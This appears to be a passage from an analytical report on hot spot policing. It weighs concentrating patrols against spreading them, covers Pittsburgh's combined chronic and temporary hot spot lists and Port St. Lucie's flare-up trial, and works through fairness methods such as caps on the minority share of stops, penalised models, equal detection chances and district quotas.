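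These findings don't show that ordinary hot spot patrols do similar harm. Some impact zones were as large as a police precinct, and the department had encouraged inexperienced officers to make stops. By contrast, short, visible visits to street corners in Pittsburgh led to almost no arrests.

Where patrols do harm, spreading them shares the harm but does not necessarily reduce it. *Long Term Exposure to Neighborhood Policing* points out that exposure adds up over the years, so differences between groups can grow during adolescence. Spreading patrols would slow that build-up on the worst streets. But if every pointless stop does the same damage, moving half of them to another street leaves the total unchanged. Spreading reduces the total only if later stops hurt a person more than earlier ones. If the first stop does the most damage, because that is when a teenager loses trust in the police,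 spreading increases the total. The effect on test scores in New York faded, though not completely, in the two years after a zone ended, which gives some hope that a break from intensive policing helps. Legewie and Fagan did not test whether two short exposures do less harm than one long one.

Another objection is that the people who bear the burden of patrols also get the benefit, since crime falls most where officers patrol. This is often true of a street as a whole, but it can be false of individuals on it. Patrols may spare a shopkeeper a robbery, while a 15-year-old boy is searched on his way home. Both are in the same cell on the analyst's map, but a net gain for that cell doesn't compensate the boy for being searched.

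### What concentration prevents

The strongest practical argument against spread is that it dilutes the policing each place receives. Ratcliffe, in *Hotspots*, complains that police commanders tend to enlarge their patrol areas without adding officers, and uses a simulation to show why this is a mistake. An invented precinct has 20 beats, each with a random amount of crime from 0 to 10, for a total of 106.8. The commander has enough officers to cut crime by 10 per cent everywhere. Ratcliffe assumes that the same officers could instead cut it by 20 per cent in ten beats, 40 per cent in five or 50 per cent in four.

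The next table shows the crimes prevented under that assumption. The last column shows the crimes prevented if the effect instead grows with the square root of the amount of patrol, so that quadrupling patrol in a beat only doubles the effect.

| Beats patrolled, worst first | Prevented if the effect grows in step with patrol | Prevented if the effect grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
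| 10 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 19 to 20 | 8.5 to 8.9 |

Ratcliffe gives a higher figure for four beats, a reduction of 22.2 per cent, but this must be a slip. No beat has more than ten crimes, so halving crime in four beats can prevent at most 20 crimes, or 18.7 per cent of the total. The published figure fits five beats. The same slip explains Ratcliffe's finding that concentrating on two beats prevents less than concentrating on four. Eliminating crime in the worst two beats would prevent at least as much as halving it in the worst four.

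The simulation can't show that concentration works, because that is one of its assumptions. If halving the number of beats always doubles the effect in each, officers have the most effect by going wherever crime is highest. Under the square-root assumption, ten beats is still better than twenty, but five is worse than either. Ratcliffe accepts that returns must diminish at some point and advises commanders to model their own precincts. Real hot spots are much more extreme than the simulation's random beats, and this difference also favours concentration. The simulation is a fair warning against assuming that an area can be enlarged without weakening the effect, but it gives little guidance on the best size.

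It also doesn't apply to every kind of spread. Doubling the number of hot spots on a shift halves the dose in each, but a commander can keep the number at three and change which three each week without reducing the dose. If a visit deters crime for only an hour or two, it works just as well in a place that officers didn't visit the week before. Rotation would lose more if the effect built up over weeks, for instance because officers got to know the street.

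The remaining drawback of rotation is that the replacement cell may have less crime to prevent. Suppose continuous patrol cuts violent crime by a quarter anywhere. Swapping two cells with nearly equal crime then barely changes total crime. But moving a patrol from a typical chronic hot spot in Pittsburgh, with 4.4 crimes a year, to a cell with 0.8, the rate in a temporary hot spot, would lead to 0.9 more crimes a year. Anyone who recommends that move should be ready to explain why the people it protects have a better claim than the people who lose the patrol.

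Those victims are often Black or Latino. Weisburd reports that progressive police chiefs see patrol as a service they owe most to communities with the most serious crime and the least money for private security. PredPol made a similar argument after researchers led by one of its founders found a way to adjust its algorithm to reduce racial differences in patrol. The company did not adopt the change, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". PredPol had a commercial interest in keeping its forecasts accurate, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If patrols protect people, moving them away from the most dangerous streets to reduce racial differences may hurt the group the move is meant to help.

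### Protection, intrusion or both

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what officers do in the places they are sent to. Weisburd, who developed hot spot policing with the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, argues that it should reduce intrusion, because officers can leave the quiet streets of a "bad neighbourhood" alone. But this doesn't help people on the hot streets, and precise targeting can go badly, as it did in New York. Weisburd's own research there found that more than half of the stops police made on street segments were on 1 per cent of the segments. Police recorded almost 700,000 stops in 2011, mostly of people who were young, poor and from minorities, and a federal court later ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional.

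Officers can also treat people better in the same places. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarises a 2022 study in which Weisburd and others combined hot spot policing with training in procedural justice, which means treating people respectfully, listening to them and explaining decisions. The combination may reduce arrests and crime and improve residents' opinions of the police in some respects, though perhaps not their wider confidence in them.

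If patrols prevent crime and officers rarely stop anyone without good reason, patrol is mainly a benefit, and the police should distribute it by need. They should concentrate it on the worst places and give turns to those that are nearly as bad. If officers make many stops that prevent nothing, the police should end those stops, since spreading them would burden more people without protecting anyone. The burden argument supports spread mainly when real protection unavoidably involves some intrusion. Even then, it supports moving patrols only among places with enough crime to justify the intrusion.

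Residents are the best judges of how much the intrusion bothers them, but surveying a whole neighbourhood can hide the views of the people most affected. In Lowell, Massachusetts, residents near treated hot spots noticed less disorder and more contact with the police, but their fear of crime and opinion of police tactics did not change significantly. *Police stops to reduce crime* likewise found no change in attitudes across whole communities, although people whom police had stopped had more negative attitudes. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81 per cent of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did, while 19 per cent wanted them to spend less. A survey for a hot spot programme should therefore include enough young men to report their answers separately.

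Culyer thinks policy-makers who answer to the public should make such judgments, with advice from experts on what works. For patrols, this means an analyst can calculate how much captured crime a programme loses for a given amount of spread, but a council or police board should decide whether to accept that loss.

### Even across places, uneven between groups

Spreading patrols over more places can divide them more or less equally between groups of people, depending on where each group lives. For example, suppose two towns, Northtown and Southtown, each have six cells with 100 residents per cell. In each town, three cells have Green residents and three have Blue. Cells A to D have nearly equal crime, with A and B slightly ahead, while E and F are quiet. The police have two patrol slots a week, which they can always use on A and B or rotate evenly through A, B, C and D.

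| Town | Residents of A, B, C and D | Weeks of patrol with the static list | Weeks of patrol with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | Blue, Green, Green, Green | Green 52, Blue 52 | Green 78, Blue 26 |
| Southtown | Green, Green, Blue, Blue | Green 104, Blue 0 | Green 52, Blue 52 |

In both towns, rotation raises the effective number of cells from two to four and the footprint from a third of the town to two-thirds. Selection entropy can't distinguish the two towns, even though rotation eliminates the patrol gap between the groups in Southtown and creates one in Northtown, where Green residents get three times as much patrol as Blue residents.

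A map can also show predictions spreading into White areas without showing which blocks they fall on. The Markup examined 131 American block groups whose populations had stayed stable enough to analyse block by block. In nearly two-thirds of them, PredPol's predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents. The same was true of 78 per cent of the 46 block groups with a White majority.

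Patrols spread equally across places can also burden some people within a place more than others. When part of New York became an impact zone, stops of Black people rose by 35 per cent and stops of White people by 22 per cent.

Whether Northtown's rotation is unfair depends again on what patrol does to people. Green residents live in three of the four cells with serious crime, so if patrol is protection, they are owed three-quarters of it, and the static list gave them too little by keeping the totals equal. If patrol is mostly intrusion, Green residents have three times the exposure of Blue residents because of where they live, and most of them have committed no crime. An analyst comparing groups should therefore calculate patrol per crime to see who lacks protection, and stops per resident to see who bears the intrusion.

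## Building separate lists for chronic and temporary hot spots

A corner that jumps from one crime a week to four still ranks below a street that has five every week when places are ranked by total crime. An analyst can therefore draw up two lists, one ranked by total crime and one by unusual increases, and the police can reserve some patrol slots for each. Temporary hot spots are then ranked only against one another. Pittsburgh has the most fully documented example of this kind of combined programme.

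Gorr and Lee had already proposed such a programme in their 2012 study of the city. Over the 21 years they examined, chronic hot spots came to account for a smaller share of serious violent crime and temporary ones for a larger share. They estimated that their proposal would cut this crime by 10 to 20 per cent across Pittsburgh, which looks too optimistic. Patrols later prevented roughly a quarter of the crime at chronic hot spots. At that rate, hot spots would have to contain 40 per cent of the city's violence for patrols to reduce it by even 10 per cent. In the later trial, the chronic hot spots had about a tenth of it.

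### The early warning system

In 2015 the same two researchers published a full procedure. It starts with a kernel density map of serious violent crime, which marks the chronic areas. Police patrol the hottest of these all the time, and the analyst watches the rest of the city for flare-ups. Simple rules determine whether crime in a place has flared up, whether the flare-up is likely to last, when to send officers and when to withdraw them. Predicting whether a flare-up will last is important because most are over within a month.

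The rules need thresholds, which are hard to set because monthly crime counts vary by chance. Suppose 500 places outside the chronic areas each average 0.3 crimes a month and their underlying risk is constant. In any month, about 18 of them will have two or more crimes by chance, but only about two will have three or more. A threshold of three therefore avoids most of the false alarms, but police would respond to a real temporary hot spot only after a third crime.

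The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and sizes of chronic area on Pittsburgh's records from 2000 to 2010. Police there made little use of hot spot patrols in that decade, so the patrols can't have distorted the records much. For each combination, the researchers compared the share of the city that officers would have had to cover with the share of crimes that would have happened where officers were working. Plotting these shares against each other gives a trade-off curve, whose slope is the extra crime reached for each extra bit of area covered. If covering another half per cent of the city reaches a further 2 per cent of crime when police add chronic areas and 3 per cent when they respond to flare-ups, they should respond to flare-ups.

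In the Pittsburgh data, once the police had covered only the hottest chronic areas, adding temporary hot spots gained more than adding further chronic ones. The chronic areas were all in large commercial districts and the housing next to them, while the temporary hot spots were scattered widely across the city. The researchers concluded that patrolling both kinds was more efficient and more equitable than patrolling either alone.

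### A network trained on deviations

For the later programme, Fitzpatrick and colleagues replaced the map and the rules with two forecasting models, both of which ranked the city's 500-foot cells every week. The chronic list uses the 12-month moving average, the most accurate of the ten models they had compared. The temporary list uses a neural network trained to forecast the amount by which a cell's crime will exceed its own usual level. If c is the number of serious violent crimes in a cell in a given week and m is its weekly average over a year, the network's target is

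y = max(0, c − m)

A cell that averages five crimes and has seven gets a target of two. If it has four, its target is zero, because the formula replaces negative values with zero.

A network learns whatever reduces its errors, so changing the prediction target changes the list. Once each cell's yearly average is subtracted from the target, identifying the cells where crime is always high reduces errors much less. To predict the remaining variation, the network has to find signs that crime is about to rise, such as a run of lesser offences or of 911 calls about gunshots.

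Replacing negative values with zero, however, puts some of the base back into the target, and for rare crimes it may be a lot. Suppose a chronic cell has a steady 0.085 violent crimes a week. A week with one crime counts as an excess of 0.915, but the many weeks without crime count as zero instead of −0.085, so the highs and lows no longer cancel out. The target averages 0.078, almost as much as the crime rate. For a cell where the rate has quadrupled from 0.004 to 0.016, it averages only 0.016. A network that learned this target perfectly would still rank the chronic cell higher. The Pittsburgh network evidently did not do this, since its list changed a great deal, but an analyst who copies the design should check for it. Either keeping the negative values or removing the chronic cells before ranking the rest would solve the problem.

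The models used 911 calls and reports of crimes with victims. According to *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, they used no racial, demographic or socioeconomic data and nothing about individual people. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also left out drug offences and arrests but included 911 complaints about drugs. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to avoid feedback from patrols, because the complaints come from the public. However, the data still reflect differences between neighbourhoods in how readily people call the police.

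### Ten cells and four patrol slots

An invented town with ten cells, four patrol slots and 50 crimes expected next week shows how the two lists fit together. For simplicity, the analyst calculates each cell's rise by subtracting its average from its forecast, whereas the Pittsburgh network forecasts the rise directly.

| Cell | Weekly average, past year | Forecast for next week | Forecast rise |
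|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| I | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| J | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If the analyst fills all four slots by volume, the list is A, B, C and D, whether the ranking uses the yearly average or the forecast. These cells are expected to have 31 of the 50 crimes, or 62 per cent. Crime in J has quadrupled, but J has no chance of a patrol.

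Now suppose two slots go to each list. A and B take the chronic slots. J has the largest rise and takes the first temporary slot. A has the second largest rise but already has a chronic slot, so the second temporary slot goes to I. The four cells should have 27 crimes, or 54 per cent, eight percentage points less than before.

In return, the list changes from week to week. Suppose A and B keep their slots for four weeks while the temporary slots go to J and I, then J and H, then H and F, then F and E. The police then visit seven cells instead of four, and the effective number of cells rises from 4 to 6.2. But if J's flare-up lasts all month, J should keep its slot.

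### How much accuracy the mixed list gives up

The loss is much smaller in a real city, where each cell has only a tiny share of the crime. To measure it, Fitzpatrick and colleagues drew a composite capture curve from past data. For each list size, they took half the cells from the top of the chronic ranking and half from the top of the temporary one, then calculated the share of the city's serious violent crime those cells captured. This mix captured about 1.5 percentage points less than the chronic list alone.

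In the year of the Pittsburgh trial, 1.5 per cent of the city's serious violent crime came to 22 crimes. If patrols prevent a quarter of the crime wherever they go, a city that chose the equal mix would have five or six more violent crimes a year than one that patrolled only chronic hot spots. That difference matters, and a council should see it in crimes as well as percentage points.

The temporary list spread selections much more widely than the moving average. Its selection entropy was 10.53 bits, equivalent to using about 1,480 cells equally, compared with 83 cells for the moving average. The network trained on ordinary counts had given 43.6 per cent of its selections to cells it selected in more than three-quarters of the weeks, whereas no cell appeared on the temporary list that often.

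In these results the combination was slightly less accurate than chronic patrols alone, whereas the 2015 study found it more efficient. The difference is probably due in part to the earlier system's weaker chronic list, which used kernel density estimation. That method was about a fifth less accurate than the moving average in the later comparison. The 2015 researchers had also tuned the thresholds on past data, and tuned rules usually do worse on new data. The later estimate is the safer guide, so a city should expect a combined programme to capture slightly less crime than chronic patrols alone.

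### Choosing the split

Pittsburgh divided its slots equally between the two lists, but the method does not require an even split. The first temporary slots lower the expected capture least because they replace the lowest-ranked chronic cells and go to the strongest flare-ups. In the ten-cell town, giving one slot to J instead of D lowers the expected capture by one crime, from 31 to 30. Giving a second slot to I instead of C lowers it by three more.

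An analyst can calculate the whole range in the same way. With k slots and a share s reserved for temporary hot spots, the list captures

C((1 − s)k) + T(sk)

where C is the crime captured by the top cells on the chronic list and T is the crime captured by the top temporary cells that aren't already on it. Running this on two or three years of past data for s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives the loss for each split. The results may show a point where the loss suddenly grows, and it makes sense to stop before it. If there is no such point, the data can't settle the split, which depends on how much accuracy the city is willing to give up.

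The town also shows why unused temporary slots should return to the chronic list. After J and I, no cell outside that list has a forecast rise, so a third temporary slot would go to a place where nothing unusual is expected and take the patrol away from B, where eight crimes are expected. It is better to set a maximum number of temporary slots than a fixed quota. A fixed quota is simpler to explain and guarantees more spread, but in a quiet week it may send officers to places that don't need them.

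### Overlaps and the length of the lists

Chronic hot spots that are also getting worse, such as cell A, will appear on both lists. Giving the second slot to the next cell spreads the programme across more places. Keeping both slots for A doubles its dose, which might be right if crime there is rising steeply, for instance after a shooting that could lead to retaliation. The police should decide in advance which to do. Otherwise, the busiest chronic hot spots could fill the temporary slots one by one, and the combined programme would become a static list again.

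The lists also need a rule for neighbouring cells. A group of robberies that straddles a grid line can raise the counts in two adjacent cells at once, or make the edge of a chronic hot spot look like a new temporary one. One visit could cover both cells, so an analyst might merge them and free a place on the list.

When police have more patrol time, the temporary list should usually stop growing before the chronic list does. Chronic cells further down the ranking have less crime, but that crime is fairly certain to continue. Further down the temporary list, the forecast rises in crime shrink towards zero, and more of the cells are ordinary ones where officers would have almost nothing to prevent.

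### How often to update

The two lists cover different timescales, so they can be updated on different schedules. Updating the chronic list every month or quarter would lose very little, because moving a 12-month average forward by a week replaces only one of its 52 weeks of data. The temporary list needs updating at least weekly, because most flare-ups last no more than about a month.

Suppose a flare-up lasts 30 days, may begin on any day, and gets patrols three days after the next list is drawn up. With a monthly list, officers will be there for an average of 12 of the 30 days. If they then stay for a full month, they will spend most of it patrolling a place that has already calmed down. With a weekly list, they will be there for an average of 23 or 24 days. A system that waits for a flare-up before reacting will cover fewer days than these figures suggest, because the analyst also needs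 a crime or two to notice it. A forecast can save this time if it detects the rise in advance.

A drawback of frequent updates is that fewer crimes occur between them. When Mohler and colleagues mapped robberies in Los Angeles by the week, the cells that accounted for a quarter of them covered 0.1 per cent of the city, compared with 0.8 per cent on a yearly map. Short periods therefore seem to give the police a much smaller area to patrol, and Mohler and colleagues recommend that they move quickly to take advantage of this. But only 2.9 per cent of the cells were still hot spots a week later, so officers who followed the previous week's map would nearly always have been in the wrong place. That overlap is nearly thirty times what random selection would give, but many of the repeated cells may be chronic hot spots that a yearly count would also have found.

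### Checking for false alarms

A temporary list can look successful even if it never detects a flare-up. If it rotates each week among cells with fairly high baseline crime, it will have high entropy, and the cells it names will have more crime than the average cell.

The analyst should compare each cell's crime in the weeks when it was on the list with its average in other weeks. If a group of cells averages 0.010 crimes in other weeks and 0.011 when listed, the model is detecting almost no rise, whereas 0.030 when listed would show that it is detecting real rises. For rare crimes, the analyst must pool hundreds of selections, because most will have no crime in the listed week whether or not the forecast was right. The test needs past data or cells that police did not patrol, because a successful patrol would hide the rise.

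Flare-ups end by definition, so crime will fall at most temporary hot spots after officers arrive, even if the officers do nothing. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show whether the patrols worked. The problem is smaller at chronic hot spots. Only a comparison with similar flare-ups that received no extra patrol can separate the effect of the police from the natural decline.

### Daily flare-ups in Port St. Lucie

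Crime analysts in Port St. Lucie, a Florida suburb of about 175,000 people, look for flare-ups of residential burglary and theft from vehicles every day, and treat them separately from long-term hot spots. Santos and Santos (2020) describe the criteria in *Proactive Police Response in Property Crime Micro-time Hot Spots*. A flare-up needs at least two crimes within 14 days in a circle with a radius of 0.2 miles, or three in one of 0.4 miles. The analysts then judge whether the crimes belong together, considering how the offender got in, the time of day, what was stolen and whether a motorway or other barrier divides the area. If so, officers receive a one-page bulletin with a map.

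For two years, officers received bulletins about 114 randomly chosen flare-ups and never learned of the other 103. Only the chief, two assistant chiefs, the two analysts and the researchers knew about the experiment. The 114 flare-ups got an average of five 20-minute visits a day for 19 days, and on most visits officers simply patrolled and encountered nothing suspicious. These flare-ups had 79 per cent fewer further crimes than the others after 15 days and 74 per cent fewer after 30. Santos and Santos found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere, and the reduction lasted for two months after the patrols ended.

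The randomisation and the secrecy make this strong evidence that the patrols worked, but the size of the effect is less certain. An earlier study of the same practice compared matched flare-ups with and without a police response and found reductions of only about 20 per cent. Santos and Santos suggest that the effect in the trial was larger partly because the comparison areas received no proactive patrol, whereas in many hot spot experiments they receive some. That may be true, but the difference between the two studies is fourfold, so the trial should be repeated in another city. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the approach "Effective" on the basis of the earlier study alone.

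The results also may not carry over to violent crime in Pittsburgh. A returning burglar is a good target for a short burst of patrol, and research cited by Santos and Santos found that returning offenders commit about 98 per cent of repeat burglaries within a week. Port St. Lucie also used far more patrol, 100 minutes a day per flare-up compared with about 35 per hot spot in Pittsburgh, although even the smaller circle covers as much ground as 14 of Pittsburgh's cells.

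The department's way of limiting its work does carry over. It has no fixed number of slots to fill, so officers didn't have to patrol a weak flare-up just to complete a list. With 114 responses of 19 days each over two years, they were patrolling about three flare-ups at a time on average. In the years before the trial, the department also had a clear rule for stopping. It required at least 14 days of patrol and considered a flare-up over once 21 days had passed without another crime. Thefts from vehicles in those years were fewer where patrols began sooner, so speed seemed to matter, at least for that crime.

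### Two lists or one score

Other programmes combine long-term and short-term risk in a single score. *Predictive Modeling Combining Short and Long-Term Crime Risk Potential, Final Report* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Perenzin, 2016) compares several combinations of crime and census data in Philadelphia. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) reported in 2017 that the best overall used the previous year's crime, the social make-up of the community and an estimate of near repeats over two weeks. The team built this model into PROVE, a program intended to be free for police departments, but warned that its calculations were based only on Philadelphia. Unlike the Pittsburgh models, it uses census data about residents, so a city that wants to keep demographics out of its forecasts would have to change it first.

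Cincinnati police have used a simpler blend for gun violence. Their score gives more points to a shooting than to a call about gunfire, and more weight to recent incidents. An incident from the past four weeks counts in full, while one from six months ago counts a fifth as much. An analyst can calculate this score in a spreadsheet and explain it to a patrol officer, which is harder with a neural network.

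Reinhart and Nagin (2017), in *The Next Step*, argue for a single statistical model that covers both lasting differences between places and how hot spots appear and disappear. Such a model would also show how certain its estimates are, which simple hot spot maps do not. Their example is Squirrel Hill, a low-crime Pittsburgh neighbourhood where robberies rose sharply from mid-November 2012 to mid-January 2013. The robberies clustered in the shopping district, which is surrounded by some of the city's more affluent streets, and a chronic list would probably have missed them.

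A single score can improve the forecast, but it doesn't guarantee a place like Squirrel Hill a patrol if the police still choose the cells with the highest scores. The self-exciting model that Mohler and colleagues tried in Los Angeles and Kent has the same limitation, although it estimates lasting and temporary risk separately. An analyst could use those estimates to make a ranking for each kind of risk, then fill the reserved slots from the temporary-risk ranking.

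## Spreading patrols by constraint, penalty, quota or rotation

A city can also spread its patrols with a single forecast by changing the rule that turns the forecast into a list. The analyst can choose the best set of cells that meets some standard of fairness, or let places with similar forecasts take turns, instead of taking the highest-ranked cells. These rules equalise different things, and several of them produce a list as static as the old one.

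### A cap on the minority share of stops

In *New preprint*, a blog post about the paper *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020), Wheeler compares two hot spots. One has 30 predicted crimes, and about 90 per cent of the people police stop there belong to minorities. The other has 28 predicted crimes, and about 50 per cent of the people stopped belong to minorities. Patrolling the second instead of the first covers two fewer predicted crimes but greatly reduces the racial imbalance in stops.

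With dozens of places, the best swaps are hard to see. Wheeler therefore uses a linear program, a method for finding the largest possible total within given limits. If officers make about the same number of stops at every hot spot, a simple version is

maximise Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = k and Σ mᵢxᵢ ≤ Mk

Here c is a place's predicted crime, m is the expected minority share of stops there, k is the number of patrol slots and M is the cap. Each x is 1 if the place is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In the example below, the police can patrol three of six places.

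| Place | Predicted crimes | Minority share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95% |
| B | 28 | 90% |
| C | 26 | 95% |
| D | 22 | 60% |
| E | 14 | 50% |
| F | 10 | 30% |

There are only 20 possible selections, so an analyst could check them all by hand. These are the best ones under different caps:

| Cap | Best selection | Minority share of stops | Predicted crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 93% | 84 |
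| 85% | A, B, D | 82% | 80 |
| 80% | A, B, E | 78% | 72 |
| 70% | A, D, E | 68% | 66 |

Place A stays on the list throughout, because the cap applies to the average and D or E can balance it. Rejecting every place above 80 per cent would leave D, E and F, with only 46 crimes. The table also shows that tightening the cap slightly can considerably reduce the number of crimes covered. The average for A, B and D is just over 80 per cent, so the police have to replace D with E and the list covers eight fewer crimes.

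It therefore makes sense to try many caps and plot the results. *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, by Wheeler, does this with simulated tax audits. Raising the share of audits expected to find fraud from 88 to 90 per cent reduced expected revenue by less than 1 per cent, but the losses became severe above about 91 per cent.

In New York, capping the minority share of people stopped sharply reduced the amount of crime that hot spots captured. Wheeler ranked cells 500 metres on a side by 12 years of violent crime. In all but one of the top 20, minorities made up at least 95 per cent of the people stopped, compared with about 90 per cent across the city and about 70 per cent of its residents. With the cap set at 80 per cent, hot spots captured 17 crimes instead of 30, or about 55 per cent of the uncapped total. Wheeler expects similarly large losses in many cities that try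 to match the minority share of stops to the share of residents, and suggests the more modest aim of not making the existing imbalance worse.

The method doesn't depend on crime records being biased, because even perfect data would send officers to minority neighbourhoods if crime were concentrated there. But the expected shares come from past stops, which partly reflect whom officers chose to stop. Officers could also meet a cap on the minority share by stopping more White people, without stopping fewer people from minority groups.

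A cap on stops also does not make the list change. If the forecasts stay the same, the program selects A, B and E every week. An analyst who wants turnover has to add a limit over time, such as no more than 26 weeks a year for any place. In the three-cell town, limiting each cell to six of the twelve weeks would make A and B alternate. Other limits can spread hot spots geographically, such as Wheeler's example of keeping them at least a mile apart. Simple sorting of the places cannot ensure that distance, but the program can, using the rule xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of places less than a mile apart.

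In the United States, any rule that uses race may also face a legal challenge. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, review concerns under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause about algorithms that use race or characteristics correlated with it. Limits on weeks or distances don't need racial data, so they should be easier to defend.

### A penalty inside the crime model

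A cap changes only the selection, but in 2018 Mohler, Raje and colleagues changed the forecast itself in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. They began with a self-exciting model in which each cell's background rate depended on its past crime and on the number of residents from each racial group.

Statisticians normally fit such a model by choosing the parameters that make the observed crimes most probable. The measure of this fit is the log-likelihood, L. Mohler and colleagues instead maximised

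L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₙ)²

For each racial group, p is the average share of its members who live in that day's hot spots. F adds up the squared differences in p between every pair of groups, so it is zero when all groups receive the same patrol per resident. The number χ sets the size of the penalty.

If the hot spots contained 4 per cent of a city's Hispanic residents, 3 per cent of its Black residents and 1.5 per cent of its White residents, F would be 0.01² + 0.025² + 0.015², or 0.00095. Values this small affect the fit only if χ is very large, and χ has no natural unit for a police board to discuss. Wheeler prefers a cap partly because a board can debate whether 80 per cent is the right limit, whereas an analyst has to adjust the penalty until the results look acceptable.

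The researchers fitted an ordinary model and a penalised one to Indianapolis crime data from 2012, separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft. For each day of 2013, they ranked the city's 300-metre cells and selected the top 50. Under the ordinary model, Hispanic residents received two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, depending on the crime. The penalty made patrol nearly equal for robbery and vehicle theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 per cent more than White residents. The penalty also moved hot spots towards the city centre and mostly White areas in the north and south.

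The ordinary model's PAI was 30 to 250 per cent higher than the fair model's. Both selected the same number of cells, so the fair model captured 23 to 71 per cent less crime. The fair model's PAI was still between 6 and just over 15, far better than random selection.

These losses are probably larger than equal patrol requires. The penalty can change the list only by adjusting a few parameters that apply to the whole city, so it can't swap one cell for a neighbour with nearly the same crime but different residents. The fitting procedure also guarantees only a local maximum, a solution that small changes can't improve. An analyst could instead keep the ordinary forecast and add a limit on patrol per resident to the linear program. This would select the cells with the most predicted crime within that limit, without distorting the forecast.

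Mohler and colleagues warn that their penalty could create a bias of its own. Equalising patrols corrects an error if biased arrests have inflated recorded crime in minority areas, but it reduces protection if more people there really are victims. The penalty is applied the same way in both cases, and the researchers leave others to determine which applies in a given city.

Penalising differences can also reduce a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. In *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, Wheeler used a similar penalty to choose five sites for a public service in Dallas. The average journey for White residents rose from 3.25 to 3.5 miles, while the average for minorities stayed at about 3.6. A police force that regards patrol as protection could avoid this problem by setting a minimum amount of patrol per crime for each group, instead of penalising the gap.

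Other allocation models use fairness terms. *Understanding Police Force Resource Allocation using Adversarial Optimal Transport with Incomplete Information* (2024) adds a fairness term to a model that assigns officers from police stations to neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* mentions a program that learns patrol assignments by trial and error and is rewarded for even coverage.

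### An equal chance of detection

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, start from offenders instead of residents. Under their rule, someone who commits a crime should have about the same chance of being caught in every district. If v officers work in a district with c crimes that day, and each officer can find one crime, they find whichever of v and c is smaller. The chance of detection is the average of

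min(v, c) / c

over many days. An allocation is fair if this chance differs by no more than a tolerance, α, between any two districts. The rule needs no data on race.

Suppose one district has ten crimes every day, another has five, and there are six officers, each of whom can catch one offender a day. Sending four officers to the first district and two to the second gives every offender a 40 per cent chance of being caught. The officers catch six offenders, the same number as if all six worked in the first district. Fairness reduces the number caught only when crime varies from day to day and officers in a quiet district sometimes have nothing to find.

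To find the best fair allocation, the program tries every combination of which district has the highest chance of detection and how many officers that district gets. Each combination determines the lowest and highest number of officers allowed in every other district. The program gives each district its minimum, then adds the remaining officers one at a time wherever another officer is most likely to find a crime that would otherwise go undetected. It keeps the allocation that detects the most crime.

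Elzayn and colleagues tested the rule on crimes reported in Philadelphia's 21 police districts from 2006 to 2016, an average of 564 a day. They divided the number of crimes detected without the rule by the number detected with it, a ratio they call the price of fairness. With 400 officers, the rule did not reduce the number of crimes detected when the tolerance was four percentage points, and with 50 officers the same was true at ten points.

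The result for 50 officers is less impressive than it sounds, because they could detect only about 9 per cent of the crimes. A tolerance of ten percentage points would therefore allow some districts to have no officers at all. A much smaller tolerance may be impossible to meet, because adding or removing one officer in the quietest district, which has about 11 crimes a day, changes the chance of detection there by roughly nine points. The result for 400 officers is more meaningful, since they could detect about 70 per cent of the crimes.

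The small loss in detected crimes also depends on officers finding crimes without fail. Elzayn and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which officers stop people at random. An offender's chance of being stopped is then the number of officers in the district divided by the number of residents, so a fair allocation assigns officers in proportion to population, regardless of crime. In the worst case, with all the crime in one of 21 equally populated districts, exact fairness would reduce the number of crimes detected to a twenty-first of what it would be without the fairness requirement. Real policing lies between these extremes.

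A police force knows only about the crimes its officers find. Elzayn and colleagues' model assumes that each officer finds one crime if there are enough, so four officers who find three crimes have found them all, but four who find four may have missed some. Their program estimates each district's crime rate from these incomplete counts and updates the allocation every day. If a new allocation would leave a district without officers, the program repeats the previous day's, so no district drops out of the data, as can happen in a feedback loop. In a simulation with 500 officers, the allocation settled well before the end of 2,000 rounds. The method assumes that daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, which fitted the Philadelphia data well.

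Equalising the chance of detection is better suited to units whose job is to catch offenders than to hot spot patrols, which mainly deter crime and rarely lead to arrests. When officers are scarce, though, the rule divides patrols nearly in proportion to crime, so a force could use it to allocate patrol slots to districts and then rank the cells within each district.

### District quotas

A much simpler way to divide the slots is to guarantee each district a minimum number. The trials of PredPol's model in Los Angeles and Kent effectively set such a quota by giving each division or district 20 boxes per shift.

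Suppose a city has six patrol slots and two districts. The six worst cells in South have 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 crimes a month, and the three worst in North have 4, 3 and 3.

| Slots guaranteed to North | Slots in South and North | Captured crimes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 0 | 45 | None |
| 1 | 5, 1 | 44 | 2% |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 41 | 9% |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 37 | 18% |

The first slot guaranteed to North reduces accuracy only slightly, because it replaces the least serious listed cell in South with the most serious one in North. Each further slot reduces accuracy more. A quota of one may therefore be easy to justify even where an equal split isn't.

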